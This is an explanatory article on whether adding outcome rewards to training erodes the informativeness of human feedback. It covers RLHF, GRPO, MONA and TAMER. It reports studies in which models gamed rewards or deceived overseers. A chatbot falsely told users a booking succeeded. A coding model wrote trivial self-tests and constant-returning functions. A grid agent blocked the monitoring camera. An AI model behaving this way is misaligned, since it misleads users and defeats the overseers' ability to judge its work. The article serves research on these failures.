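# Does adding reward terms to training make human feedback on AI systems less informative?

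## Human critiques, outcome rewards and what "informative" means

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first train a model to predict text and then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Some scores come from people's judgements and others from automatic checks on results, and many developers combine the two.

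Suppose a model writes a Python function to merge two customer lists without duplicates. A reviewer comments that the function silently drops every customer whose e-mail field is empty, and that two variable names are misleading. The function still passes all ten tests in its test suite, because none of the test lists contains an empty e-mail field. The reviewer's comment is a critique, meaning feedback in words on what is right or wrong in an output and why. The test result is an outcome reward, a number that depends only on what the output achieves, here 1 for a pass.

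Suppose developers train a model on both a reviewer's critiques and a reward for passing tests. If the same reviewer later finds no faults in a new program, the program may be good, or the model may have learned to write programs whose faults this reviewer misses. Researchers disagree about whether adding the test reward makes the second explanation more likely, and much of the disagreement is about how the reviewer's judgements are used to train the model.

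### How judgements become a reward

Human feedback covers any judgement a person makes of a model's output, whether an approval, a rating, a comparison or a written critique. The standard way to train on it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

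About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of many further prompts, about 33,000 in the training set. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and on these comparisons the researchers trained a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number r. Training fits these numbers so that the gap between two outputs predicts which one a labeller would prefer:

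P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Labellers should pick A 50% of the time when the gap is zero, about 73% when it is 1, and about 88% when it is 2.

In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, answers new prompts. The reward model scores the answers in place of human judges, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise the scores.

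So the human signal is noisy well before anyone adds another reward to it. Labellers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted the choices of the left-out group about 70% of the time. Most of the comparisons also concerned outputs of the earlier, imitation-trained model, and only some concerned outputs of a policy that had already gone through reinforcement learning. A reward model can therefore end up scoring a kind of output on which it has seen few human reactions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, raises the same worry: an old reward model may no longer suffice to supervise the current policy. Its remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on new samples, with 10% of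 the older data mixed in. (The labels there came from checking answers by rule, not from people.)

InstructGPT's training objective also combined human feedback with other terms. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained model, and in the main version they added a term for predicting ordinary text, which repaired drops in performance on standard language benchmarks. Neither term measures whether an answer is right, whereas the controversy is about terms meant to measure quality by something other than people's opinion.

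This pipeline also can't use written comments directly, so the reviewer's remark about the empty e-mail field has to become a rank or a rating before a reward model can learn from it. Developers can instead show the AI system the text of the critique or have it imitate a corrected program. These methods behave differently enough from this pipeline that one of the main views on the question is based on them.

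### Outcome rewards and the weighted sum

Training on mathematics and programming can do without a reward model, because a machine can check the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a model, R1-Zero, without any human judgement of its outputs. For maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. The only other reward term, weighted equally, was for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

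DeepSeek did not use trained reward models on these reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking (high scores for outputs that exploit a flaw in the reward) in large-scale runs. It did use them for the full R1 model, which also had to be pleasant to use. The second reinforcement-learning stage combined rule-based rewards on reasoning prompts, reward models for helpfulness and safety on general prompts, and a term for keeping the reasoning in one language. Only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps included the preference-based rewards, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. In the example DeepSeek documents, the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, falls. The preferences behind that reward came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of answers four times, so the example is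 good evidence about learned reward models but only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

The simplest way to use both kinds of signal on one output is a weighted sum:

R = a·F + b·O

Here F is the feedback score, usually from a reward model, O is the outcome reward, and the weights a and b set how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Each component of such a total is a reward term. Suppose program A passes the tests but gets a poor review (O = 1, F = 0.2), while program B fails them but gets a good review (O = 0, F = 0.9). With both weights at 1, A scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. If the developers double a, B scores higher, 1.8 to 1.4, even though the programs and the reviewer's opinions of them are the same.

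*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper on training with several rewards, reports that adding the terms up and training on the total is common practice. DeepSeek also writes its R1 reward as a sum, but correctness rewards applied to reasoning prompts and reward models to general ones, so the two seem to have been combined more within a batch than on the same output. The language term, equal to the share of words in the target language, was added to all the other rewards. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the reasoning readable but made coding results slightly worse, a typical trade-off for an added term.

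### From reward to update

The total R still has to become a change in the policy. Much recent work does this with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in that paper, 16 for R1), each output gets its reward, and the method computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

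Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token (a word or part of a word) in an output gets the same advantage. If a program has one bad line and twenty-nine good ones, the bad line therefore gets the same advantage as the good ones.

If two of four programs pass the tests, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the passing programs and −1 for the others. If only one passes, its advantage is about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all four pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the tests on this prompt. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on alternative training losses,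 mentions the small constant that the formula needs in its denominator for such cases. It adds that, more generally, how informative the advantage is depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards.

Suppose all four programs pass the tests and the reviewers score them 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The term b·O is the same for all four, so it drops out when the method subtracts the mean. The weight a on the reviewers' scores also cancels, because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction (ignoring the small constant). The advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4 whether a is 1 or 0.01. So if a developer gives the reviewers a tiny weight, intending them only to break ties, the reviewers' scores alone determine the update on every prompt that the model has mastered. On prompts where some programs pass and others fail, a weight of 0.01 means the reviewers' scores have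 almost no effect.

### When a score stops tracking quality

Reward misspecification is a gap between what a reward term scores highly and what its designers want. Both terms in the example have this gap. A function that loses customers passes all ten tests, and a reviewer with five minutes may give high marks to code that merely looks tidy. The gap does little damage unless someone selects hard for the score. For example, if a model has never trained on those ten tests, a pass is decent evidence that its function works.

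Training applies strong selection pressure, which makes Goodhart's law relevant. The law is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from his writing on British monetary policy, was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. Lambert quotes this version in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits the modern formulation to a 1996 text by Hoskin and traces many of its ideas to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975.

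Gao and colleagues also measured the law in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for the human judges, trained policies against a proxy model that imitated it, and tracked both scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the finding that as the policy moves away from its starting point, the gold reward rises roughly with the square root of the distance and then declines. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.) The stretch where the proxy reward still improves while the true reward falls is called over-optimization. Lambert considers it unavoidable in RLHF because the reward there is a learned approximation, whereas reward functions in traditional reinforcement learning are meant to capture the task completely. A suite of ten tests falls somewhere between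 the two, because it applies the same checks every time but is far from covering the whole task.

The gold judge in that experiment was itself a fixed model, so the curve shows a proxy diverging from the model it imitates, not whether people's own judgements get worse. For this reason, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. The oracle reward measures what the designers want, such as whether a program is correct. Measuring it typically requires experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation, so Wen and colleagues used two datasets with known answers or ready-made tests. The human reward is the judgement people give the output in limited time. The training reward is the cheap proxy that the policy trains on. If a policy exploits only the proxy, people can still recognise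 its outputs as bad and reject them. To mislead people too, it has to learn tricks that work on them as well as on the proxy, which Wen and colleagues regard as harder and more harmful.

Such a policy has learned feedback gaming, a tendency to win favourable feedback without the quality that the feedback is meant to track. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, for which they trained models on approval from simulated users. In one set-up, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Admitting the failure tends to bring negative feedback, and over training the chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how often real users would reward the lie. The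 mechanism needs a judge who cannot see everything that matters and training based only on that judge's reaction, whether the judge is real or simulated.

### Measuring information in bits

Feedback is informative to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the true quality of an output. Information theory measures this reduction in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit, and so does learning for certain whether a program is correct when half of all programs are. The mutual information I(F;Q) is the average reduction in uncertainty about true quality Q from seeing the feedback F.

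A calculation with made-up figures illustrates the scale. Half of a model's outputs are correct, and judges approve 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones (their false positive rate). They therefore approve 55% of all outputs, and 73% of the approved outputs are correct (40 out of 55). Uncertainty about a judge's verdict is 0.99 bits when the output's correctness is unknown and 0.80 bits when it is known. The difference, about 0.19 bits, is the average information a verdict gives about correctness. Although these judges are not bad, that is less than a fifth of the 1 bit needed to know whether an output is correct.

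If the false positive rate rises to 48% and nothing else changes, the verdict's information drops to about 0.08 bits, and only 62.5% of approved outputs are correct. This rise of 18 percentage points is about what Wen and colleagues measured for programming tasks after RLHF. The approval rate also rises, from 55% to 64%, so a developer who tracks it sees an improvement.

### Where the information can go missing

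People who claim that extra rewards make feedback less informative may mean any of three different losses, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

**Judge error.** Judges may become less accurate on the outputs that the policy now produces, which is the loss in the calculation above. Feedback gaming is one cause, but this can also happen without any gaming, when training removes the mistakes that judges catch easily. Suppose that 60% of the wrong programs at the start contain obvious faults, which judges approve 10% of the time, and 40% contain subtle faults, which they approve 60% of the time, giving the example's overall false positive rate of 30%. If training on test results then cures every obvious fault and leaves the subtle ones, the false positive rate doubles to 60%. A verdict then carries only about 0.02 bits of information, even though 80% of all outputs and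 84% of approved ones are now correct.

In any before-and-after comparison, a fall in bits or a rise in the false positive rate can come from a policy that deceives or from one that has improved unevenly. Wen and colleagues partly control for this by computing false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The mistakes after training may still differ in kind from the earlier ones, so researchers also need to look at what the outputs contain.

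Feedback may be **redundant**, adding little to what the outcome reward already supplies. The conditional information I(F;Q|O) measures what the feedback still reveals about true quality once the outcome is known. For example, the original judges provide 0.19 bits on their own, and a test suite that passes every correct program and one in five wrong programs provides about 0.61 bits. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated to the tests' gaps, the two together provide about 0.68 bits, so the judges add only about 0.07 bits to the tests.

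By this measure the feedback has lost almost two thirds of its value, but the developers know far more about their programs than before. With a perfect test suite the judges would contribute nothing, which would be a reason to give them other work. For a fixed set of outputs, an extra measurement can never lower the total information, since I(F,O;Q) is at least as large as I(F;Q). Any real harm must come from training on the reward, which changes the outputs, or from how the signals are combined.

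Whether redundancy is harmless in practice depends on what counts as quality. If Q means "passes a thorough test suite", reviewers can add little to the results of that suite. If Q includes keeping customers with no e-mail address, and no test checks for that, the critique in the opening example is the only evidence about it. A critique can also be more informative alongside a test score than alone. For example, the remark that no test uses an empty field is hardly any evidence about a program by itself, but it is a good reason to trust a perfect test score less.

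The content of the feedback may be lost before the model is updated. The reviewer's sentence about the empty e-mail field becomes a rating of, say, 0.4. A sentence about slow and repetitive code might also become 0.4, and the training algorithm would treat the two the same. A reward model then approximates the rating, the weighted sum merges it with the test result, and the group comparison rescales the total. Liu and colleagues found that this last step can give identical advantages to different combinations of rewards. Once a step removes a distinction, later steps cannot restore it unless another signal carries it.

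This can happen even when the reviewers are as accurate as ever and their comments contain things that no test would reveal. The fix is then to change the pipeline, for example by handling the two rewards separately or having the model read the critique itself, since more careful reviewing would not help much. How informative the feedback is also depends on who uses it. Developers who read the written reviews still get everything the reviewer noticed, including the missing customers, while those who track only the total reward get as little information as the algorithm does.

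## The view that added reward terms make human feedback less informative

People who hold this view mostly worry about judge error. They expect an outcome reward to push the policy towards outputs whose faults reviewers miss. For example, suppose a model can respond to a programming task in three ways. It can do honest work, which passes half of the tests. It can take a visible shortcut, such as code that plainly looks up the expected answers. Or it can take an unnoticed shortcut, which games the tests in a way the reviewer doesn't spot.

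| Output | Feedback score | Outcome reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Visible shortcut | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Unnoticed shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

Training on feedback alone discourages the visible shortcut but doesn't favour the unnoticed one over honest work, because both score 0.8. Training on the tests alone favours shortcuts whether or not a reviewer would notice them. Only training on the sum of the two makes the unnoticed shortcut the single best choice. This holds for any positive weights, because the unnoticed shortcut does at least as well as either alternative on both terms and strictly better on one.

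Because GRPO compares outputs within a group, this makes training discourage honest work. In a group with one output of each kind, honest work has an advantage of about +0.7 under feedback alone, so training makes it more likely. Under the sum, its advantage is about −0.5, and only the unnoticed shortcut has a positive advantage, about +1.4.

If the policy starts out producing the three kinds of output equally often, a feedback score carries about 0.25 bits about whether an output is honest, because a score of 0.2 always means the output is a shortcut. Training on the sum to completion leaves only unnoticed shortcuts, which all score 0.8, so the scores then carry no information. Reviewers are still as good at catching visible shortcuts as before, but a developer who sees only scores of 0.8 can't tell this policy from one that has learned to always be honest.

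### Supervising process instead of outcomes

The general position behind this worry predates most of the experiments on it. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) wrote *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* at Ought, which was developing an AI research assistant called Elicit. The paper places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each step. At the other, developers optimize the whole system end to end and supervise only the final result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules, not because they had watched very similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI systems on the same grounds.

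They give two reasons. The first is that many important tasks have no usable outcome data, because nobody can wait decades to find out whether a forecast about vaccines was right. The second is reward misspecification. A capable enough system will eventually raise an outcome measure by whatever means is easiest, which could include compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

They also expect most systems to end up somewhere in the middle, and one of their examples is close to the table above. A business advisor could imitate the actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and then use predicted long-term metrics to choose between several that look similarly good. This sounds like a modest use of outcomes. Yet honest work and the unnoticed shortcut also look equally good to the reviewer, so a metric that only breaks ties would pick the shortcut every time. (Stuhlmüller and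 Byun don't draw this conclusion themselves.)

Their own concern about mixed systems is that outcome optimization tends to spread. Developers can nearly always improve a system on any one metric by adjusting all its parts to raise that metric, and the parts soon stop making sense on their own. For example, when a question-answering system's web search step is trained on human queries, a person can judge whether a query is sensible. But if developers train that step on whatever leads to highly rated final answers, as in another of the post's in-between examples, a strange-looking query may be excellent or part of a trick, so the person's opinion of it is less informative.

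Stuhlmüller and Byun nonetheless think the world is probably in good shape if, around the time AI becomes transformative, most systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome optimization. In the table, however, any positive weight on the tests favours the unnoticed shortcut. The two are compatible if a small amount of optimization stops before the policy finds that shortcut. The post doesn't estimate how much optimization counts as small, and it includes no experiments.

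### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, turns a version of this position into a training method and tests it. The method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, a policy gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy, and at least two of the strategy's steps are necessary for that reward but insufficient on their own. Someone who checks the steps one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

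Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the reward it earns and on all the rewards that come later in the episode:

ordinary target for step i = r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

Here γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that sets how much later rewards count. MONA cuts off everything after the current step and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

MONA target for step i = immediate reward(i) + approval(i)

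The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the chances of doing well in the rest of the task. A model trained this way can still carry out long plans, but training only reinforces a step if it brings immediate reward or looks useful to the overseer. In a post on the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as getting foresight from the human-designed reward and none from the optimization.

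The paper also includes a formal version of the claim, based on diagrams of which quantities an action can influence and which of those count towards the agent's objective. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its action, but no reason to set up a trick that would earn reward only in later steps.

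This only works if the approval doesn't depend on observed outcomes. If the overseer waits until the end of an episode, sees a high score, and then approves the steps that led to it, the approval reintroduces the later rewards that MONA had cut off. In the extreme case, the overseer does the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help. In the second, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues, without seeing what it does. The main language-model experiments used this kind of approval. Approval based on simulated outcomes is further down the list, and approval based on real outcomes is last.

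Even a very good forecaster can make the overseer's feedback less informative. If the overseer consults a prediction market, traders may foresee that a hidden trick will earn a high reward and bid accordingly, and the overseer will then approve the trick without understanding it. This approval mostly repeats the information in the outcome reward and no longer reflects the overseer's own judgement of the step.

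Farquhar and colleagues tested one construction from the unsafe end of the list. In a two-step task, the model was supposed to ignore a particular fact, although using it would raise its reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to use the fact in a way that an automated monitor didn't catch. With MONA, it scored roughly as high as possible without using the fact. The researchers then let a frozen model finish the task and used the resulting reward as approval for the first step. The hacking returned, even though the optimization was as short-sighted as before.

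### A model that writes its own tests

In the experiment closest to the table, the model helps decide how its own work will be scored. Farquhar and colleagues cleaned and extended a public set of basic Python exercises to get 649 training problems and 500 evaluation problems, each with ten to twenty reliable tests. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. It was already good at such exercises, so they left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They think this subtly affected what the model tried during training.

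Each episode had two steps. First, the model read the problem and wrote ten test cases. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each test, giving 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The rating for the step was the average of these scores, which did not measure whether the tests checked different aspects of the problem. In the second step, the model wrote a program. Its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long code. The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

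Both methods used the same scores from the same judge. They differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the earlier decision about which tests to write. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the test-writing step on the judge's feedback plus this later reward, whereas MONA trained it on the judge's feedback alone and trained the programming step on the test results.

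The scoring rules make the temptation easy to calculate. Ten copies of one correct test get a rating of 1. Nine varied, correct tests and one with a wrong expected output get 0.93. Suppose the model's program passes 70% of the varied tests. Leaving out the terms for length and format, the total under ordinary reinforcement learning is 0.093 + 0.7, or about 0.79. If ten copies of a trivial test allow a program to pass every time, the total is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Under MONA the two sets of tests differ by only 0.07 on the judge's scale. (That small difference also favours the trivial tests, but MONA didn't learn to write them.)

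Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved higher reward during training, but its programs did much worse on the reliable tests. The transcripts show how this happened. After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were making fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinarily trained model was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word in a string, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested full sentences and single letters.

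After about 500 steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. The length penalty probably made the problem worse, since returning the input takes fewer characters than sorting it. Later in training, the ordinarily trained model settled on functions that returned a constant.

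The judge was still right about these tests in a narrow sense, because each copy of a correct test is also correct. But a high rating no longer indicated a useful set of tests. This matches the table's prediction for cases where an outcome reward favours whatever the judge overlooks. The result is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a language model, but weaker evidence about people, because the judge was another model and the researchers deliberately gave it a blind spot. They also compared the training reward with results on the reliable tests, and did not measure how informative the ratings were before and after. Tests on human judges are needed to find out whether real reviewers lose accuracy in this way.

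### Longer plans in a small grid

The third experiment replaces the language model with a simple agent on a 4-by-4 grid, where longer sequences of actions are practical. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent gets a reward of 1 for every box, so it can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers based the approval on how valuable each position would be to a policy that behaved as intended.

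With myopic optimization the agent didn't learn to block the camera, and with longer planning horizons it did. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA ended with hacking in 0.0% and intended behaviour in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack. So the method can also remove a hack that the agent has already learned.

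These near-perfect figures depend on near-perfect approval. Heath also replaced the calculated approval with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and hacked behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that mostly fails also has few chances to hack, so the pilot can't show whether learned approval is safe or too weak to teach the agent anything.

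MONA would not solve the problem in the table at the start of this section, either. Its target is the sum of an immediate reward and an approval term. If a single output earns both the test result and the review, as in the table, MONA adds them and favors the unnoticed shortcut, as any other method would. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does nothing about single-step hacking. In the programming experiment, their model sometimes wrote a long chain of special cases that returned the expected answer to each test, and the length penalty removed the incentive to do this. Their evidence therefore supports keeping later outcomes out of the training of earlier steps, which is narrower than the claim that every added reward term makes feedback less informative.

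### The cost of training without outcomes

Even if outcome rewards make human feedback less informative, giving them up might be too great a sacrifice. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, raises this objection to a version of process-based supervision he heard from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In that version, the AI may think in private for hours between steps, but no training signal depends on the real-world consequences of its actions. One of the MONA authors later confirmed that MONA is the same idea.

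Byrnes asks the reader to imagine working on a project and caring only about how the next proposed step would look to a boss who audits it without carrying it out, not about whether the project succeeds. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to e-mail the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the auditor can't know that without understanding a great deal about the design so far. Because the AI is indifferent to the project, she has to be able to pick out this proposal from a thousand or a million similar ones as the one that makes progress, not just confirm that it is reasonable. Byrnes expects such audits to become nearly as much work as redoing the project.

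He also expects the AI to miss actions whose value people can't see in advance. His example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. He thinks the loss would be very large for AI powerful enough to transform the world, but that the systems of 2023 might lose nothing or even benefit.

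Farquhar and colleagues concede much of this. They write that MONA gets less of the measured reward almost by definition, and that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with it. They don't recommend it for current systems. But they prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly reflects the value of continuing as that expert would. How much performance MONA gives up therefore depends on how good the overseer is, as Byrnes also argues.

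The objection seems weaker for everyday tasks. In the discussion under the post, one author considers an AI agent that books a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu link, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. In the test-writing experiment, the MONA model wrote better programs than the model trained with outcome rewards. Whether outcome rewards make a system more capable depends on how well they measure what the designers want.

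### Where the table could be wrong

The table assumes that the outcome reward is higher for shortcuts than for honest work. If it were higher for honest work, adding it would help honest work win, and the opposing view starts from that case. The table's assumption is realistic for some automatic scoring, at least in evaluations. In a June post, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (the length of task the model completes half the time) at 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success.

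A second assumption is that the reviewer is completely fooled. If the reviewer misses the shortcut but feels vaguely uneasy about the work, and scores it 0.7 instead of the 0.8 that honest work gets, the weights start to matter. Honest work then has the highest total, but only if the developers give feedback more than five times the weight of the outcome reward from the tests.

The table also makes feedback-only training look safer than it is, because it leaves out any output that reviewers like better than honest work. Byrnes accepts that process-based supervision avoids rewarding an AI for seizing power in the real world, but he still expects this kind of supervision to train the AI to manipulate its auditors. He thinks the explanations attached to each step would become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and false in places the auditors can't check. Williams and colleagues' ticket-booking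 chatbot learned to lie even though its training included no test score. Researchers who blame an added reward term for uninformative feedback therefore have to show that the feedback gets worse with the term than without it.

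## The view that added reward terms support human feedback

The table in the previous section assumes that the shortcut reviewers miss also passes the tests. Suppose it fails them instead. It might be a program that reads well but skips the hard part of the task, so that a reviewer who doesn't run the code misses the problem and the tests catch it. Only one outcome reward changes:

| Output | Feedback score | Outcome reward | Sum |
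|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Visible shortcut | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Unnoticed shortcut | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Feedback alone can't distinguish honest work from the unnoticed shortcut, and the tests alone favour the visible shortcut, but their sum favours honest work. Any positive weight on the tests makes honest work score higher than the unnoticed shortcut. However, the tests must have less than 1.2 times the weight of the feedback, or the visible shortcut will score higher than honest work.

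In a GRPO group with one output of each kind, the advantages are about +0.9 for honest work, +0.5 for the visible shortcut and −1.4 for the unnoticed one. So training also reinforces the visible shortcut at first. Once the unnoticed shortcut becomes rare, the visible one's reward falls below the group mean and training discourages it too.

The two views therefore differ only on the outcome reward for the shortcut that reviewers miss. Honest work gets 0.5 from the tests, so adding them favours the shortcut if it gets more than 0.5 and honest work if it gets less. The shortcut's reward depends on who controls the tests. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, the model could raise it by writing trivial tests for itself. Using the reliable tests that the researchers kept for evaluation would probably have lowered it.

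The outcome reward also has to measure the right outcome. Williams and colleagues' chatbot told users that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. A reward for successful bookings would give 0 to both this lie and an honest admission, so it wouldn't favor honesty. A reward for statements that match the booking system's records would give 0 to the lie and 1 to the admission.

### Dividing the work between people and rewards

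On this view, automatic checks should cover what machines can measure, and people should judge the rest. If a test suite already confirms that a function merges two customer lists without duplicates, the reviewer can instead check what happens to customers with no e-mail address, which no test covers. This works best if developers change what they ask reviewers for, because a reviewer who still gives one overall mark will mostly repeat the test result.

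An early version of the argument comes from work on game-playing and robot-like agents. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the reward from the environment as poor in information but flawless. In chess, for example, the environment might give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. A person watching can judge each move as it happens, with its long-term effects in mind, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

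Knox and Stone call the environment's reward flawless by definition, because it specifies what counts as optimal behaviour. It is therefore an oracle reward, so a policy can't score highly on it by doing the wrong thing. Anyone who applies their argument to a language model has to show that the outcome reward is close to an oracle, which people who hold the opposing view deny.

### Approval buttons and environment rewards

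Knox and Stone's method, TAMER+RL, builds on an earlier one, TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns a function H that predicts this feedback for each action in each situation, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER agents learn quickly but often stop improving at a level that ordinary reinforcement learning eventually exceeds. Knox and Stone designed TAMER+RL to combine TAMER's fast early learning with the higher final performance of reinforcement learning.

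The researchers tested eight combinations on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. The agent loses a point for every time step. Nineteen people had trained TAMER agents on the task, and the researchers used the feedback models from the best trainer and a middling one. The reinforcement learning algorithm estimates Q, the total future reward expected from each action.

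Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, took the four combinations that had been largely effective and tested them again on Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They counted a combination as fully successful if it beat both reward alone and feedback alone, in total reward and in performance at the end of training.

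| Combination | Use of predicted feedback H | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Add β·H to the reward | Beat reward alone; beat feedback alone only at the end | No significant effect |
| Q augmentation | Add β·H to Q when acting and when learning | Beat reward alone; beat feedback alone only at the end | Full success, but significantly weaker than the two below |
| Action biasing | Add β·H to Q only when acting | Full success | Full success |
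| Control sharing | Take the action with the highest H, with probability β | Full success | Full success |

Of these methods, adding feedback to the reward is the closest to the weighted sum, and it performed worst. The best two leave the reward unchanged and use the feedback only to steer which actions the agent tries. In both, β shrinks over time, so the environment's reward determines the final behaviour.

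These experiments are good evidence that human feedback can help an agent learn from a reward, but they don't test whether adding a reward improves the feedback. The trainers had finished before the agent saw any reward, so the reward could not have affected the quality of their feedback.

The 2012 paper also includes a version in which the person can step in while the agent is learning from reward. Human training that began after 20 or 25 episodes of learning from reward alone worked better than human training from scratch in three of four comparisons, and about equally well in the fourth. Learning from reward may have produced behaviour on which feedback was more useful, but the agent was also better by then. Each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer was one of the authors. Knox and Stone warn that good feedback is harder to give when an agent's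 behaviour changes often, and that control sharing can cause this by switching abruptly between two policies.

### Critiques between practice sessions

Also in 2010, Judah, Roy and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, tested a combination on ten users who didn't know the system. The agent commanded five units against five enemies in the strategy game Wargus. A user replayed a battle, stopped at any point and marked any available action as good or bad. (These critiques gave no reasons, so they contained less than a written review.) The agent then practised alone, with rewards for damaging and killing enemies and penalties for its own losses. Training maximized this objective:

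λ × (estimated game reward) − (1 − λ) × (disagreement with the critiques)

The system used game results to set how much the critiques counted. It tried eleven values of λ between 0 and 1, ran the policy that each one produced, and kept the policy that scored best.

The researchers first reran the training offline with the critiques of four users. Scores are the winning side's remaining hit points, counted as negative when the agent lost. After 100 practice battles, the agent trained on reward alone still lost on both maps, scoring −79 and −34. With all of a user's critiques added, the agent won, scoring between 88 and 161.

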